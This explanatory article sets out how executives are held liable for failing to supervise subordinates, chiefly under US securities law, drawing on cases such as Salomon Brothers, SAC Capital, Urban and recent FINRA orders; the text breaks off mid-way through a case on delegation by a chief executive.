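# Failure to supervise: when executives answer for violations by the people under them

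## What failure to supervise means and how it differs from other liability

A leader is liable for failure to supervise when someone under them breaks a rule and the leader did not do enough to prevent it. Frederick Cammarano, for example, managed the New York office of Spartan Capital Securities, a brokerage firm. On 21 April, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA, 2026), which regulates US brokerage firms, suspended him from any supervisory role for 18 months and fined him $15,000. Brokers under him had traded customers' accounts far too often, which earned commissions and lost the customers money. ThinkAdvisor's *Branch Manager Suspended at Firm Accused of Widespread Churning* (2026) reports that the trading involved 114 accounts, nearly $10 million in trading costs and nearly $8 million in losses.

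FINRA found that Cammarano knew of several warning signs, which lawyers call red flags, and did not properly look into them. It did not find that he had placed any of these trades. According to FX News Group's *FINRA suspends, fines former Spartan Capital Securities' branch manager* (2026), the red flags included accounts that appeared on exception reports month after month and notices from FINRA that the firm's brokers were trading too much. Cammarano settled without admitting or denying the findings.

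In general, a leader is liable for failure to supervise when someone under their authority commits a breach (the underlying violation) and the leader does not take adequate steps to prevent or stop it. The leader's own fault is the failure to act. The same idea appears in college sport, criminal law, company law and the law of war, under various names and with very different penalties. The question now also arises for companies that build advanced AI, where the breach may come from an AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction) rather than an employee.

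### Five questions

Whoever writes or applies a rule of this kind has to settle five things:

1. Who is the supervisor?
2. What did the subordinate do?
3. What did the supervisor know, or have reason to know?
4. What steps would have been enough?
5. What sanction follows?

Each question has a fairly clear answer in one small case. Allan Boomer was managing partner and chief compliance officer of Momentum Advisors, a New York investment adviser, and directly supervised its chief operating officer, Tiffany Hawkins. The facts come from *In the Matter of Momentum Advisors, LLC and Allan J. Boomer* (2025), a settled order of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Hawkins took about $223,000 from businesses, including dry cleaners, that a fund advised by the firm had invested in. She spent most of it on holidays and clothes, in more than 100 debit card transactions.

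She hid this from Boomer, but he saw signs of it. In 2022 the reported cost of replacing customers' garments rose sharply. By the middle of that year he knew that she had not paid her income tax and that she feared a lien on her bank account. In November he urged her to cut travel spending but did not find out why it had grown. In August 2023 she told him that she had mistakenly put about $18,000 of personal holidays on company cards, and he still added no controls. The SEC imposed an $80,000 penalty and barred him from supervisory roles for twelve months. The penalty also covers his own breach in causing the fund to pay off loans that a company he and Hawkins controlled should have helped repay, which benefited that company by $346,904. The SEC (2025) announced that Hawkins agreed to a $200,000 penalty and an industry bar.

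Most cases are harder on at least one of the five. Sometimes the whole dispute is about who the supervisor was. In a case before FINRA (2025), a chief compliance officer named Cacace argued that "with one minor exception" he had never supervised anyone at his firm. He said that he had taken the job on the condition that he would not supervise anyone, and that he had no power to discipline the brokers.

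A leader is usually liable only if a subordinate committed a violation, because otherwise there was nothing the leader failed to prevent. The main exception is a duty to have an adequate supervisory system. In April 2026 FINRA fined Andes Capital Group, a Chicago brokerage, $25,000, partly because its written procedures described a customer-protection rule only in general terms. FINRA identified no injured customer in its summary of the case.

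Leaders can delegate tasks, but delegating is not always enough to meet their duty to supervise. John Lowry, chief executive of Spartan Capital, the firm where Cammarano was a branch manager, assigned a colleague to answer FINRA's requests for documents, and she accepted. FINRA's hearing officers faulted him for repeatedly failing to step in after he learned that the firm was not complying. They fined him $30,000 for this and suspended him from supervisory posts for two years. His appeal was pending when FINRA reported the case in June 2026, so neither sanction was yet in force.

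### Why executives are normally shielded

All of these cases depart from the ordinary rule. A company is a legal person, distinct from the people who own and run it. Strictly speaking, limited liability protects the owners, who can lose only what they invested if the company cannot pay its debts. Under a related principle, the company answers for its own wrongs, and executives answer to outsiders only for wrongs they took part in.

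Catalano, in *Someone Should Have Done Something!*, traces this to an old common-law distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it. A person ordinarily has no legal duty to stop a co-worker from breaking the law, and courts have applied the same reasoning to corporate directors and officers. In a 1943 case that Catalano cites, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a director or officer who knowingly takes part in a wrongful act may be personally liable to those it harms, but one who merely fails to act is not. Directors may well owe the company a duty to guard against misconduct by its staff, but an injured outsider normally cannot sue on that duty.

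A rule that punishes a manager for inaction needs a special source, usually a statute. Congress enacted one for US brokerages, and the law professor James Fanto explains why in *The Vanishing Supervisor* (2015). Brokerages had been small partnerships whose owners could supervise everyone. After the Second World War they grew into regional and national chains, and the owners came to rely on branch managers. Congress let the SEC sanction those managers directly, a form of liability that Fanto notes did not exist in agency law or company law. Catalano, a lawyer who heads a broker-dealer practice, objects to the result because he thinks the SEC has since put on individuals a responsibility that Congress placed mainly on firms.

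Limited liability does not protect an owner from liability for his own failures as a supervisor. Marc Harrison owned nearly all of Reid & Rudiger, a New York brokerage, through a holding company. Its two founders, Clifford Reid and Edward Rudiger, traded 20 customers' accounts so heavily over almost six years that the customers lost about $2.7 million. One account needed a yearly return of more than 111% to cover its costs. FINRA's *Order Accepting Offer of Settlement* (2026) bases Harrison's liability on the firm's written procedures, which made him and the compliance chief, Kelli Mezzatesta, directly responsible for supervising the founders' trading. Neither of them ever calculated that cost ratio for any account. FINRA suspended both from supervisory posts for three months, fined them $5,000 each and ordered 20 hours of training. It permanently barred the founders and expelled the firm.

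### Neighbouring kinds of liability

Failure to supervise differs from vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for an employee's wrong without any fault of its own. If a delivery driver runs someone over on the job, the delivery company owes damages however carefully it trained him. Catalano's two reasons for the rule are that it pushes employers to supervise and that it moves the loss onto the business. The rule does not extend to the driver's manager, who isn't the employer, as the California Supreme Court held in *Malloy v. Fong* in 1951. People often confuse the two kinds of liability, and the mistake is common even among lawyers. In *Coach accountability reduces vicarious liability*, for example, Greenberg applied the term to a 2012 rule on head coaches in US college sport. Under that rule, a coach could avoid liability by showing that he had promoted compliance and monitored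 his staff, a defense that vicarious liability does not allow.

Failing to supervise also differs from taking part in the offence or aiding it. A branch manager who tells a broker to run up commissions, or helps to disguise the trades, is himself a wrongdoer. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* has separate entries for violating the securities laws, for willfully aiding a violation, and for failing reasonably to supervise another person who commits one. An executive can fall under more than one of these entries. Rudiger churned accounts himself and, as chief executive, also answered for the firm's poor supervision.

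Control-person liability is closer to failure to supervise. Under section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Liability of controlling persons and persons who aid and abet violations*, anyone who controls a violator is jointly and severally liable with that violator, so a claimant can collect the whole sum from either. If a company deceives investors and goes bankrupt, the investors can pursue the majority shareholder who ran it from behind the scenes. The controlling person is not liable if they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. The main difference from failure to supervise is that section 20(a) is meant to give victims another party to collect from, while a supervision case is mostly meant to discipline the manager.

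In tort, the law of private wrongs, a victim can sue for negligent supervision, claiming that the employer was itself careless, for instance because it left an employee with a known history of violence alone with customers. These suits usually target the employer, not an individual boss. In New York they mostly concerned personal injury or property damage until the state's highest court revived a claim for financial loss in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, a fraud case. In *NY Court Expands Employer Liability for Economic Harm Due to Negligent Supervision*, Beaumont expects the decision to matter for employers well beyond that case.

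Command responsibility, in the law of war, is the harshest related doctrine. A general whose troops massacre prisoners can go to prison for it even if he never gave the order. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* (Public.Law), the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, covers a military commander who knew or "should have known" that forces under his effective control were committing crimes, and who failed to exercise proper control over them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stresses that this is not strict liability. A court may not simply presume what the superior knew, and the superior has to take only the steps within his power.

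Cammarano's offence was bad supervision, and FINRA never called him a fraudster. Under Article 28, by contrast, a commander is criminally responsible for his troops' own crimes, which may require intent, even though he may only have been careless. Some international lawyers object to this odd feature of command responsibility.

### The ladder of fault

Rules on leaders' liability differ most in how much blame they require. From least to most, the rungs are:

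- Strict liability, which needs no proof of intent, knowledge or carelessness. An employer's vicarious liability is of this kind. For individual executives the nearest thing is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which US courts can convict an officer of certain public-welfare offences that he or she had the power to prevent, with or without knowing of them.
- Negligence, which means doing less than a competent person in the same position would have done. "Should have known" is the usual sign of it, and it is the standard for military commanders under Article 28.
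- Recklessness, which means being aware of a serious risk and ignoring it. When an employee trades on inside information, the U.S. Code allows a penalty against a controlling person who "knew or recklessly disregarded" the likelihood of it and failed to take appropriate steps. Merely employing the trader is not enough.
- Bad faith, which means knowingly abandoning the duty, as when directors make no attempt to monitor the company's legal risks. Delaware courts use this standard for directors and officers.
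- Knowledge, which means that the leader actually knew of the violation, or knew that it was coming, and let it happen.

The order is rough, and recklessness and bad faith overlap a good deal. One rule can also set more than one standard of fault. Article 28 is stricter with military commanders than with civilian superiors. Under its second paragraph, which CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)* reproduces, a civilian superior must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A minister who never read the reports might therefore escape liability where a colonel would not.

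It also matters what a leader has to have known about to be liable. Boomer knew of odd expenses and an employee in money trouble, but not of the theft. In Rudiger's case, FINRA looked instead at what he knew about the quality of the supervision. It found that he knew his supervisors were not checking the cost ratios, and that he knew or should have known this was unreasonable. He was one of the two brokers they were supposed to supervise, which made it hard for him to claim ignorance. The chief executive of a large firm will rarely know of a particular breach, but will quite often know that nobody is checking.

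The burden of proof can also affect how strict a rule is in practice. Section 20(a) gives a complete defense to anyone who acted in good faith and did not induce the violation, but the defendant has to prove good faith. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Securities—Good Faith Defense to Controlling Person Liability*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, the defendant can do so only by showing that they maintained and enforced a reasonable and proper system of supervision. This is close to a negligence standard, except that the defendant bears the burden of proof.

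### Who can impose a sanction

Regulators brought most of the cases above. The SEC is a government agency, while FINRA is a not-for-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for its member firms under the SEC's oversight. Both can fine a supervisor, but the fines in these cases were small compared with the customers' losses, and losing the supervisory role is the more telling sanction. Cammarano, Boomer, Harrison and Mezzatesta all temporarily lost the right to supervise, though none of those orders barred them from the industry altogether.

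Prosecutors can seek prison, but they have to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt. When shareholders sue directors or officers on the company's behalf, any damages go to the company. Injured investors who sue under section 20(a) collect any damages for themselves.

Private associations can punish leaders too, without a statute, because their members have agreed to follow the rules. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs most US college sport, can suspend a head coach over violations by assistants. Under the penalty scale that Greenberg set out in 2013, the most serious cases carry a suspension of between half a season and a full season.

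## Reasonable supervision in US securities law

Two provisions of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let the SEC punish supervisors at brokerages. Section 15(b)(4)(E) lets it discipline a brokerage that has "failed reasonably to supervise" a person who violates the federal securities laws. Section 15(b)(6) lets it discipline individuals at the firm for the same failure, from a branch manager up to the chief executive. In 1975 Congress added matching provisions for investment advisers, which cover hedge fund managers as well as small firms like Boomer's.

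### What the SEC has to prove

The SEC must prove an underlying violation, a supervisor responsible for the violator, and a lack of reasonable supervision. The violation must be of federal securities law or of a few related rules that Congress added later. Catalano points out that a breach of state law or of an industry's ethical code is not enough, but that the violator need not be an employee of the firm. Congress never defined who is "subject to" a person's supervision, and lawyers still argue about it.

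The word "reasonably" sets a negligence standard, according to Fanto, so the SEC does not have to show that the supervisor meant to allow a violation. It also does not have to show that good supervision would have stopped the violation. Catalano describes how the SEC reached that position in 1969, in a case about the brokerage Paine Webber. A salesman in its Cleveland office had misled customers into trading too much. A hearing examiner recommended dropping the charges against the firm and the office manager, partly because there was no evidence that a more careful manager would have caught the salesman. The commissioners disagreed and censured both because the supervision was poor "in the very area in which violations occurred". The rule is therefore harsher than ordinary negligence law, where a victim usually has to show that the carelessness caused the harm.

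### The defence, and Rule 3110

The statute also gives supervisors a defence if they meet two conditions. The firm must have had procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation as far as practicable. The supervisor must also have reasonably carried out his own duties under those procedures, with no reasonable cause to believe that people were ignoring them.

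Suppose a broker convincingly forges customers' signatures, although his firm has a sensible manual and his branch manager makes every check in it. The manager isn't liable. He would lose the defence if he skipped the checks or knew that his deputy was skipping them. Harrison, the owner of Reid & Rudiger, would have failed on the second part of the defence, since he did not do the supervision his firm's procedures assigned to him.

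Fanto explains that the firm has to create the procedures, while an individual supervisor only has to follow them. This helps a branch manager at a well-run firm, but if a firm lacks proper procedures, the first part of the defence fails for everyone there.

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires every member firm to have such a system, reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. In Fanto's account, the firm has to write procedures for each line of business, assign every broker to a qualified supervisor, and assign someone to watch the supervisors. It must have someone review brokers' trades and their correspondence with the public. It must also inspect its own offices, generally using inspectors who don't report to the manager of the office they inspect. Two companion rules require the firm to test the system every year and its chief executive to certify that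 the firm has processes for keeping the procedures up to date.

Buying software does not fulfill a firm's duty to supervise. LPL Financial, a large brokerage with many independently owned branches, used an automated system to flag unsuitable purchases of certain risky, hard-to-sell investments, but the system often missed them because of programming errors. FINRA fined the firm $1 million in 2014. Fanto worries that automated monitoring makes senior executives overconfident and that brokers learn to exploit its gaps.

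### Why Congress departed from agency law

Under ordinary agency law, a regulator cannot punish a branch manager for supervising badly. The manager and the broker are both agents of the brokerage, so a manager who neglects his job has only broken his agreement with the brokerage, and it is up to the brokerage to complain.

Until 1964 the SEC could discipline only the brokerage itself. It could revoke the firm's registration, which effectively closed it, or suspend the firm from the industry's self-regulatory association. Either sanction could hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. Catalano describes how the SEC worked around this problem by suspending a firm briefly and naming particular managers as a cause of the suspension. Being named could shut managers out of the industry, because a brokerage that employed them put its own membership in the association at risk.

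Salesmen in several branches of the brokerage Reynolds & Co. had cheated customers, and in 1960 the SEC held that managers who failed to supervise them had in effect participated in the fraud. Three years later it applied this theory to the managing partner of Sutro Brothers, whose salesmen were helping customers to borrow more than the rules allowed. He had banned the practice, and there was no evidence that he took part in it, but he had set up no procedure to find out whether it was continuing.

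A Senate report said that proceeding against a whole firm was "awkward and may be unfair". The 1964 amendments let the SEC proceed against individuals directly, after giving them notice and a chance to be heard. Fanto adds that the SEC had doubts about branch managers. Many were successful brokers who were too busy to supervise. The others tended to be less successful brokers who lacked the authority to control the brokers whose commissions they shared. Personal liability gave both kinds of manager a reason to act against their short-term interest.

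### Salomon Brothers

Salomon Brothers was a leading dealer in US government bonds. The Treasury sold these bonds at auction and did not let any bidder bid for more than 35% of an issue at a single yield. Paul Mozer, who ran Salomon's government bond desk, evaded the limit by entering extra bids in customers' names without their knowledge. The dates below come from the SEC's 1992 settled order, *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund, Thomas W. Strauss*.

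- 21 February 1991: The Treasury auctions $9 billion of five-year notes. Mozer bids the maximum of $3.15 billion for Salomon, and enters two more bids of the same size in customers' names. Salomon ends up with 56.7% of the notes.
- 24 April: Mozer has received a Treasury letter that mentions one of the false bids. He confesses that bid to his boss, John Meriwether, and says that he has never done it before or since. Meriwether tells him that his conduct is career-threatening.
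- 25 April: Meriwether tells the firm's president, Thomas Strauss, and its chief legal officer. In an auction the same day, Mozer bids $1 billion more in a customer's name than the customer had authorised.
- 29 or 30 April: The three of them meet the chief executive, John Gutfreund. The lawyer says that the February bid was a criminal act, and they agree to report it to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Nobody brings up investigating Mozer or restricting what he does.
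- 22 May: Mozer enters another false bid, for $500 million.
- 10 June: Gutfreund meets Treasury officials to discuss the May auction. He does not mention the February bid.
- 12 July: Outside lawyers looking into the May auction learn of the February bid and widen their investigation.
- 9 August: Salomon finally tells the government.
- 18 August: Gutfreund, Strauss and Meriwether resign.

The SEC faulted the three executives for doing almost nothing for three months after Mozer confessed, each thinking that someone else was responsible for acting. It did not accuse them of taking part in the false bids. The executives settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the firm separately paid $290 million.

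| Officer | Whom he expected to deal with Mozer | Fine | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Gutfreund, chairman and chief executive | The other executives | $100,000 | Agreed never again to be chairman or chief executive of a securities firm that the SEC regulates |
| Thomas Strauss, president | Meriwether and the chief legal officer | $75,000 | Six-month suspension from the industry |
| John Meriwether, vice chairman | The people he had told, unless they instructed him otherwise | $50,000 | Three-month suspension from the industry |

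The SEC used the case to explain what a supervisor must do on learning of misconduct. He must find out what happened and whether there was more of it, or make sure that somebody else does. In the meantime, he must supervise the employee more closely and limit what the employee can do. If several supervisors are involved, they must agree on who does what. Telling one's own boss is not enough. The SEC accepted that Meriwether was right to go to Strauss at once, but he still had to act as Mozer's supervisor until somebody told him not to. A chief executive who learns of serious wrongdoing is ultimately responsible for making sure that the firm investigates it and prevents more.

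Salomon could have done all of this with little effort. Checking the paperwork for the February auction would have revealed the second false bid. The firm could have stopped Mozer from handling customers' bids for a few weeks, or confirmed those bids with the customers. In late June, after bad press about the May auction, Gutfreund and Strauss told him not to bid aggressively, so they had the power to restrain him.

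It is less clear how many violations they could have prevented. The April auction took place the day after Mozer confessed, before Gutfreund had heard about the confession. The May bid is the only one that all three had a realistic chance of stopping.

### When reporting upwards might be enough

A middle manager, George Kolar, made a better version of Meriwether's argument in a case decided by an SEC administrative law judge (*In the Matter of George J. Kolar*, 1999). He oversaw 120 brokers in four Detroit-area offices of the brokerage Dean Witter. The SEC's enforcement staff alleged that one of the brokers, Dean Turner, had sold customers about $13.6 million of notes that Dean Witter had not approved. The notes were part of a Ponzi scheme, and the customers lost at least $10 million.

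In August 1992 an outsider warned Kolar that Turner was selling the notes. The staff said Kolar did nothing but accept Turner's denial. Kolar replied that he had immediately told his own supervisor, who consulted the firm's lawyers. He then interviewed Turner and looked at his tax documents, as instructed, and reported back. Nobody told him to do anything more. The staff wanted to suspend him for nine months, keep him out of supervisory jobs for another twelve, and fine him $20,000. Turner's immediate manager, Raymond Basile, had already settled for a three-month suspension, nine more months without supervisory work, and a $5,000 fine.

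Kolar had received a tip rather than a confession, and he made some inquiries. But the SEC had said in the Salomon order that supervisors cannot rely on an employee's unverified word. Whether his supervision was reasonable depends largely on whether tax papers supplied by the suspect count as verification. Calling a few of Turner's customers would have been a far better test.

The supervision cases of 2025 and 2026 mostly involve smaller firms, but the failures resemble those in earlier cases. Regulators found that Boomer and Cammarano had not properly followed up on warning signs. FINRA's hearing officers faulted Lowry for a lapse much like Strauss's. Lowry had delegated a task to a colleague and did not step in when he learned that it wasn't being done.

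### Steven Cohen and SAC Capital

In July 2013 the SEC (2013) charged Steven Cohen with failing to supervise two portfolio managers, Mathew Martoma and Michael Steinberg, who it said had traded on inside information. Cohen founded and owned SAC Capital, a group of hedge fund firms that managed about $15 billion. Nobody had confessed to him, so the case against him rested entirely on red flags.

Martoma had bet heavily on Elan and Wyeth, two drug companies jointly testing an Alzheimer's treatment. A doctor who chaired the trial's safety committee was passing him confidential data. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Steven A. Cohen* (2016), Cohen saw several signs that something was wrong. In March 2008 an analyst asked him whether Martoma actually knew something or just had a strong feeling. Cohen answered "tough one" and said he thought Martoma was "the closest to it".

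In April, analysts told Cohen that a different doctor seemed to have seen unpublished results. Cohen forwarded the message to Martoma to follow up. Under the firm's code of ethics, employees with any doubts about contacting such doctors were supposed to consult the compliance officer or general counsel first.

At the end of June Martoma said he planned to buy more Elan shares. On Sunday 20 July he told Cohen in a 20-minute phone call that he was no longer comfortable with the investment. The selling began the next morning. When the full results disappointed investors at the end of the month, Elan's share price fell by more than 40%. The funds had made profits and avoided losses of about $275 million, and Martoma later received a $9 million bonus.

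These signs are much harder to explain away together than separately. Each could be innocent, because hedge funds pay people to know doctors and investors change their minds. But the SEC only had to show that a reasonable manager would have investigated. Cohen could have asked his compliance department to find out where Martoma was getting his information. The firm's own records showed that it was paying the doctor who leaked the results.

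The charge about Steinberg was smaller. Cohen had received an email suggesting that employees had inside information about Dell's coming earnings report. He sold his Dell shares, and after the announcement he wrote to Steinberg, "Nice job on Dell." A jury convicted Steinberg in December 2013, but prosecutors dropped the case in 2015, after an appeals court made it harder to convict people who receive inside tips secondhand. The dismissal removed the underlying violation, and the SEC's final order against Cohen relies on Martoma alone.

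The SEC can sometimes pursue a supervision case after a setback in the criminal courts. A jury acquitted Turner on 16 of 19 counts, but the SEC could still try to prove his violations in its case against Kolar, because its judges require only proof that a violation more likely than not occurred. Steinberg's case was different because the appeals court had changed what counted as a violation.

Cohen settled in January 2016 without admitting or denying the finding, on terms described in the SEC's *Steven A. Cohen Barred From Supervisory Hedge Fund Role* (2016). He could not hold a supervisory role at any broker, dealer or investment adviser until 2018, which kept him from running funds with outside investors' money. He also had to hire an independent consultant and allow SEC inspections. The announced terms included no fine for Cohen, though his companies had already agreed to pay more than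 $600 million to the SEC and had paid $1.2 billion to resolve criminal charges.

In 2013 the SEC raised the possibility of financial penalties and a bar from the whole financial services industry. According to SEC Actions' *The SEC’s Cohen Settlement*, the settlement was not the result the agency had sought.

### A duty that needs no underlying violation

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, issued an order about Cohen based on the SEC's finding. Its own supervision rule, Rule 166.3, is broader than the SEC's. It requires firms and individuals registered with the CFTC, except employees with no supervisory duties, to diligently supervise the handling of customers' accounts and the rest of their regulated business. Failing to do so is itself a violation, so the CFTC does not have to prove that a subordinate broke the law, although a subordinate's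 violation is often the best evidence of poor supervision.

Jon Corzine, a former governor of New Jersey, is probably the best-known executive charged under this rule. He ran MF Global, a futures broker that collapsed in October 2011 after unlawfully using nearly $1 billion of its customers' money. In 2017 he agreed to pay a $5 million penalty and never to work for a futures broker again. Because MF Global had broken the law, his case did not test the difference between the two rules. The difference would matter most if a supervisor was careless but nobody under him committed a violation.

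### Whose duty is it?

Catalano thinks the SEC has misread its own statute. In his account, Congress wanted to encourage firms to build good supervisory systems, with industry bodies setting the standards. He reads Section 15(b)(4)(E) as only punishing people who neglect a duty to supervise they already have, not as creating that duty. An individual's duty would normally consist of the tasks the firm's procedures gave him.

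The SEC kept the language of the Reynolds case, which called for "utmost vigilance" at even "a remote indication" of irregularity. After a fraud is discovered, someone can nearly always find a remote indication of it. Catalano concludes that managers cannot know in advance what the law requires of them, and that firms have less reason to invest in central systems. He cites a 2000 treatise reporting that the SEC had never dismissed a supervision claim against a brokerage.

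In its Paine Webber decision, the SEC had said that the 1964 provision in substance codified the standards already set in the agency's own cases. The Senate report partly supports this. It describes the provision's "primary purpose" as letting the SEC reach "more directly supervisory personnel who fail to discharge their responsibilities", and it says managing partners are responsible for seeing that the firm has proper procedures and follows them. But it also says that a supervisor is not "an absolute guarantor" of other people's conduct, which is hard to reconcile with a standard of utmost vigilance.

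Holding individuals liable also has a practical case behind it. Fanto, writing several years before Catalano, argues that a manager who works alongside brokers understands the pressures on them and can spot misconduct that automated surveillance cannot. Brokers also learn more from how their manager behaves than from head office messages.

Catalano is more persuasive about the standard than about who should have to meet it. Congress expressly extended liability to individuals, and executives who answered only for their assigned tasks could protect themselves by leaving the assignments vague. On the facts of Salomon, Meriwether would still be liable under Catalano's approach, because the firm had formally put him in charge of supervising Mozer's desk. Gutfreund might be too, since Catalano accepts that people who control a firm can answer for its failings. Strauss, who called the meetings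 and then assumed that others would act, would have the best chance of escaping liability.

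## Who counts as a supervisor

Donald Feuerstein, Salomon's chief legal officer, was not in Mozer's chain of command, and the SEC never charged him. But in a report issued with its 1992 order against the three executives, the agency concluded that he too had become one of Mozer's supervisors. Feuerstein agreed to the report's publication without admitting or denying its contents.

### The test from the Salomon report

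Under the SEC's test, a person is a supervisor if they have "a requisite degree of responsibility, ability or authority to affect the conduct" of the wrongdoer. Whether they do depends on the facts of each case. Feuerstein met the test because the executives told him about the false bid to get his advice and involve him in their response. From then on he shared the duty to act and could not be "a mere bystander". He advised them to report the bid, but he did not start an inquiry, propose limits on Mozer or tell the compliance department.

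Four days after the report came out, SEC commissioner Roberts pointed out the importance of the word "or" in its test. His *Failure to Supervise Liability for Legal and Compliance Personnel* (1992) compared the test with the case of Arthur Huff, a PaineWebber compliance officer whom the SEC had cleared the year before. The four commissioners who decided that case agreed on the result but not on the reason. Two said that Huff was not a supervisor because he could not hire, fire, reward or punish the salesman. In their view, a supervisor needs both authority and responsibility to control the activity in question. Roberts and the chairman left that point open and found that Huff had done his limited job reasonably.

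The SEC cited the first pair's opinion in a footnote to the Salomon report, as if the two tests matched. Roberts doubted that they did. The Salomon test left out the word "control", and because it used "or", someone with influence but no formal power could meet it.

The SEC had already been moving in this direction. In 1990 it sanctioned Gary Chambers, a compliance chief, because his firm's manual made him responsible for having adequate procedures. Roberts noted that it wasn't clear whether Chambers could discipline the people who broke the law. In March 1992 the SEC faulted the general counsel of First Albany, who could take away a broker's commissions and impose small fines. He had warned a branch about possible problems but never checked whether the branch fixed them.

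### Theodore Urban

Theodore Urban was general counsel of Ferris, Baker Watts, a brokerage with headquarters in Baltimore and Washington. The facts come from *In the Matter of Theodore W. Urban* (2010), a decision by the SEC's chief administrative law judge, Brenda Murray.

Stephen Glantz joined the firm as a broker at the start of 2003, with an $800,000 signing bonus, and within about two years he ranked second in sales. He traded customers' accounts excessively and without permission. He also helped inflate the share price of Innotrac, a small company that filled orders for internet retailers. A fund run by his gambling friend David Dadante did much of the buying and borrowed heavily from the firm to pay for the shares. Glantz later pleaded guilty to securities fraud and went to prison.

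Urban ran the legal and compliance departments. He also sat on the board and the Credit Committee, which dealt with unusual loans to customers, but he had no power to hire, fire or discipline brokers. Louis Akers, the head of retail sales, had that power. Akers once told a meeting of branch managers that the compliance director belonged to Hitler's Third Reich. His division brought in at least 70% of the firm's revenue, and the chief executive, Roger Calvert, deferred to him.

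| Date | Red flag | What Urban did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | Compliance staff report that the firm's customers own about 40% of Innotrac's freely traded shares and that supervision of Glantz has broken down | Questions Glantz and his branch manager in Ohio, and presses Akers and his deputy, Patrick Vaughan, to improve supervision | The Credit Committee restricts the fund's purchases. The managers promise to supervise Glantz but do not |
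| January 2004 | The fund's debt to the firm passes $16 million, because staff did not apply the committee's limits | Goes straight to Calvert, then tells the committee in writing that it is still unclear who supervises Glantz | The committee tightens the limits. Calvert does nothing about supervision |
| November and December 2004 | Examiners report that Glantz lacks proper supervision. He then buys 77,000 Innotrac shares for three customers on a day when the fund is selling | Has staff call the customers, who knew nothing about the trades, and recommends firing Glantz | Akers refuses, and offers to supervise Glantz himself |
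| 2005 | Glantz breaks the terms of this special supervision, and a trading manager warns of possible price manipulation | Relies largely on his compliance director's reports | Glantz resigns in December, and the firm agrees to give him a clean leaving record |

Urban never took the problem to the board. He testified that he told Calvert about his recommendation and Akers's refusal. Calvert denied knowing, but Murray found that Urban was credible and Calvert was not. By his own account, Urban did not ask Calvert to overrule Akers. He also did not mention Glantz's supervision to an SEC examiner who interviewed him several times in early 2004, though she did not ask about it.

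The SEC's enforcement staff argued that Urban should have gone to the board and, if it did nothing, resigned and reported the matter to regulators. They wanted to bar him from supervisory roles and fine him $100,000 for each failure. The Salomon report lists the same three steps for a lawyer or compliance officer whose managers fail to act. But as Roberts stressed, the SEC wrote only that the response "may include" these steps.

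Murray thought that earlier cases required her to treat Urban as Glantz's supervisor, because most of the firm generally followed Urban's advice and he had dealt with Glantz on the Credit Committee's behalf. The first reason is weak, since Glantz worked in the one division that ignored Urban's advice. Murray accepted that the test, read literally, would give Glantz a great many supervisors. The staff's expert witness had already counted the head of operations and the credit risk manager as Glantz's supervisors, at least for some purposes.

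She then found that Urban had acted reasonably, and she dismissed the case. He had followed up on the warnings, and several senior managers had lied to him or hidden what they knew. She also thought an appeal to the board would have been futile, because the board looked to Calvert for guidance and four of Akers's twelve fellow members worked for Akers.

That last point is the least convincing. The chief financial officer, who was on the board, had urged the firm to expel Dadante's fund. Even if Urban had lost the vote, the directors could not later have claimed ignorance. Urban's conduct in 2005 is also harder to defend than his earlier conduct. By then he knew that Akers had not kept his earlier promises, and his compliance director had told him that it was hard to get records showing that Akers was doing the special supervision.

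Both sides appealed. According to *SEC Issues FAQs on Supervisory Liability of Broker-Dealer Compliance and Legal Personnel*, a briefing by the law firm Katten, only two of the five commissioners took part in the January 2012 decision, and they disagreed. Under the SEC's rules, the tie meant that the case was dismissed and Murray's decision was "of no effect". Urban was free of the charge, but neither of Murray's findings stands as a precedent. In *Doing The “Right Thing” Finally Pays Off for General Counsel of Broker-Dealer*, Kelley Drye welcomed the result but noted that it left open when a lawyer or compliance officer becomes a supervisor.

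### The 2013 questions and answers

In September 2013 the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets tried to settle some of this by publishing answers to common questions. The staff kept the Salomon test. But according to Katten, they said that lawyers and compliance officers do not become supervisors solely because of their job, or solely by advising managers, helping to fix a problem or taking part in a committee.

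The SEC staff would look instead at whether the firm had clearly given the person supervisory authority or the person had assumed it, and whether the person could hire, reward or punish the employee, or otherwise stop the violation. The Supreme Court had recently held, in an employment discrimination case, that only someone with formal power over a worker's job is a supervisor. The staff declined to adopt that limit for securities law.

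Under these answers, neither of Murray's reasons would be enough to make Urban a supervisor. He might still have been at risk, because he did more than advise. In February 2004, for example, he told Glantz in writing to stop accepting orders for Innotrac until the Credit Committee had met. The staff could have treated that as assuming authority. Katten suggests that firms write procedures that carefully separate line managers' supervision from the compliance department's monitoring and advice.

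### When a chief executive delegates

Chief executives, by contrast, are responsible for the whole firm's compliance, except for any part they can show they delegated to somebody else. In the SEC's *In the Matter of Thomas R. Delaney II and Charles W. Yancey* (2015), an initial decision by another of the agency's judges, Jason Patil, both sides accepted two conditions for reasonable delegation. The person who takes over must have the knowledge and experience to do the job, and the chief executive must take reasonable steps to see that it gets done. A chief executive who has reason to know that the other person is doing the job badly is responsible again.

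Charles Yancey ran Penson Financial Services, a Dallas firm that settled trades for other brokers and lent out shares from its customers' accounts. When a customer sold shares that were out on loan and the borrower did not return them in time, an SEC rule required Penson to buy or borrow replacements by the market's open on the sixth business day after the sale. Michael Johnson, who ran stock lending, knew the deadline but let his department wait until the afternoon. Penson broke the rule at least 1,500 times in three years. The only quantifiable benefit to the firm was $59,000.

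Yancey originally supervised Johnson. He said that in August 2008, before the violations began, he handed that job to Philip Pendergraft, a co-founder of Penson and the chief executive of its parent company.

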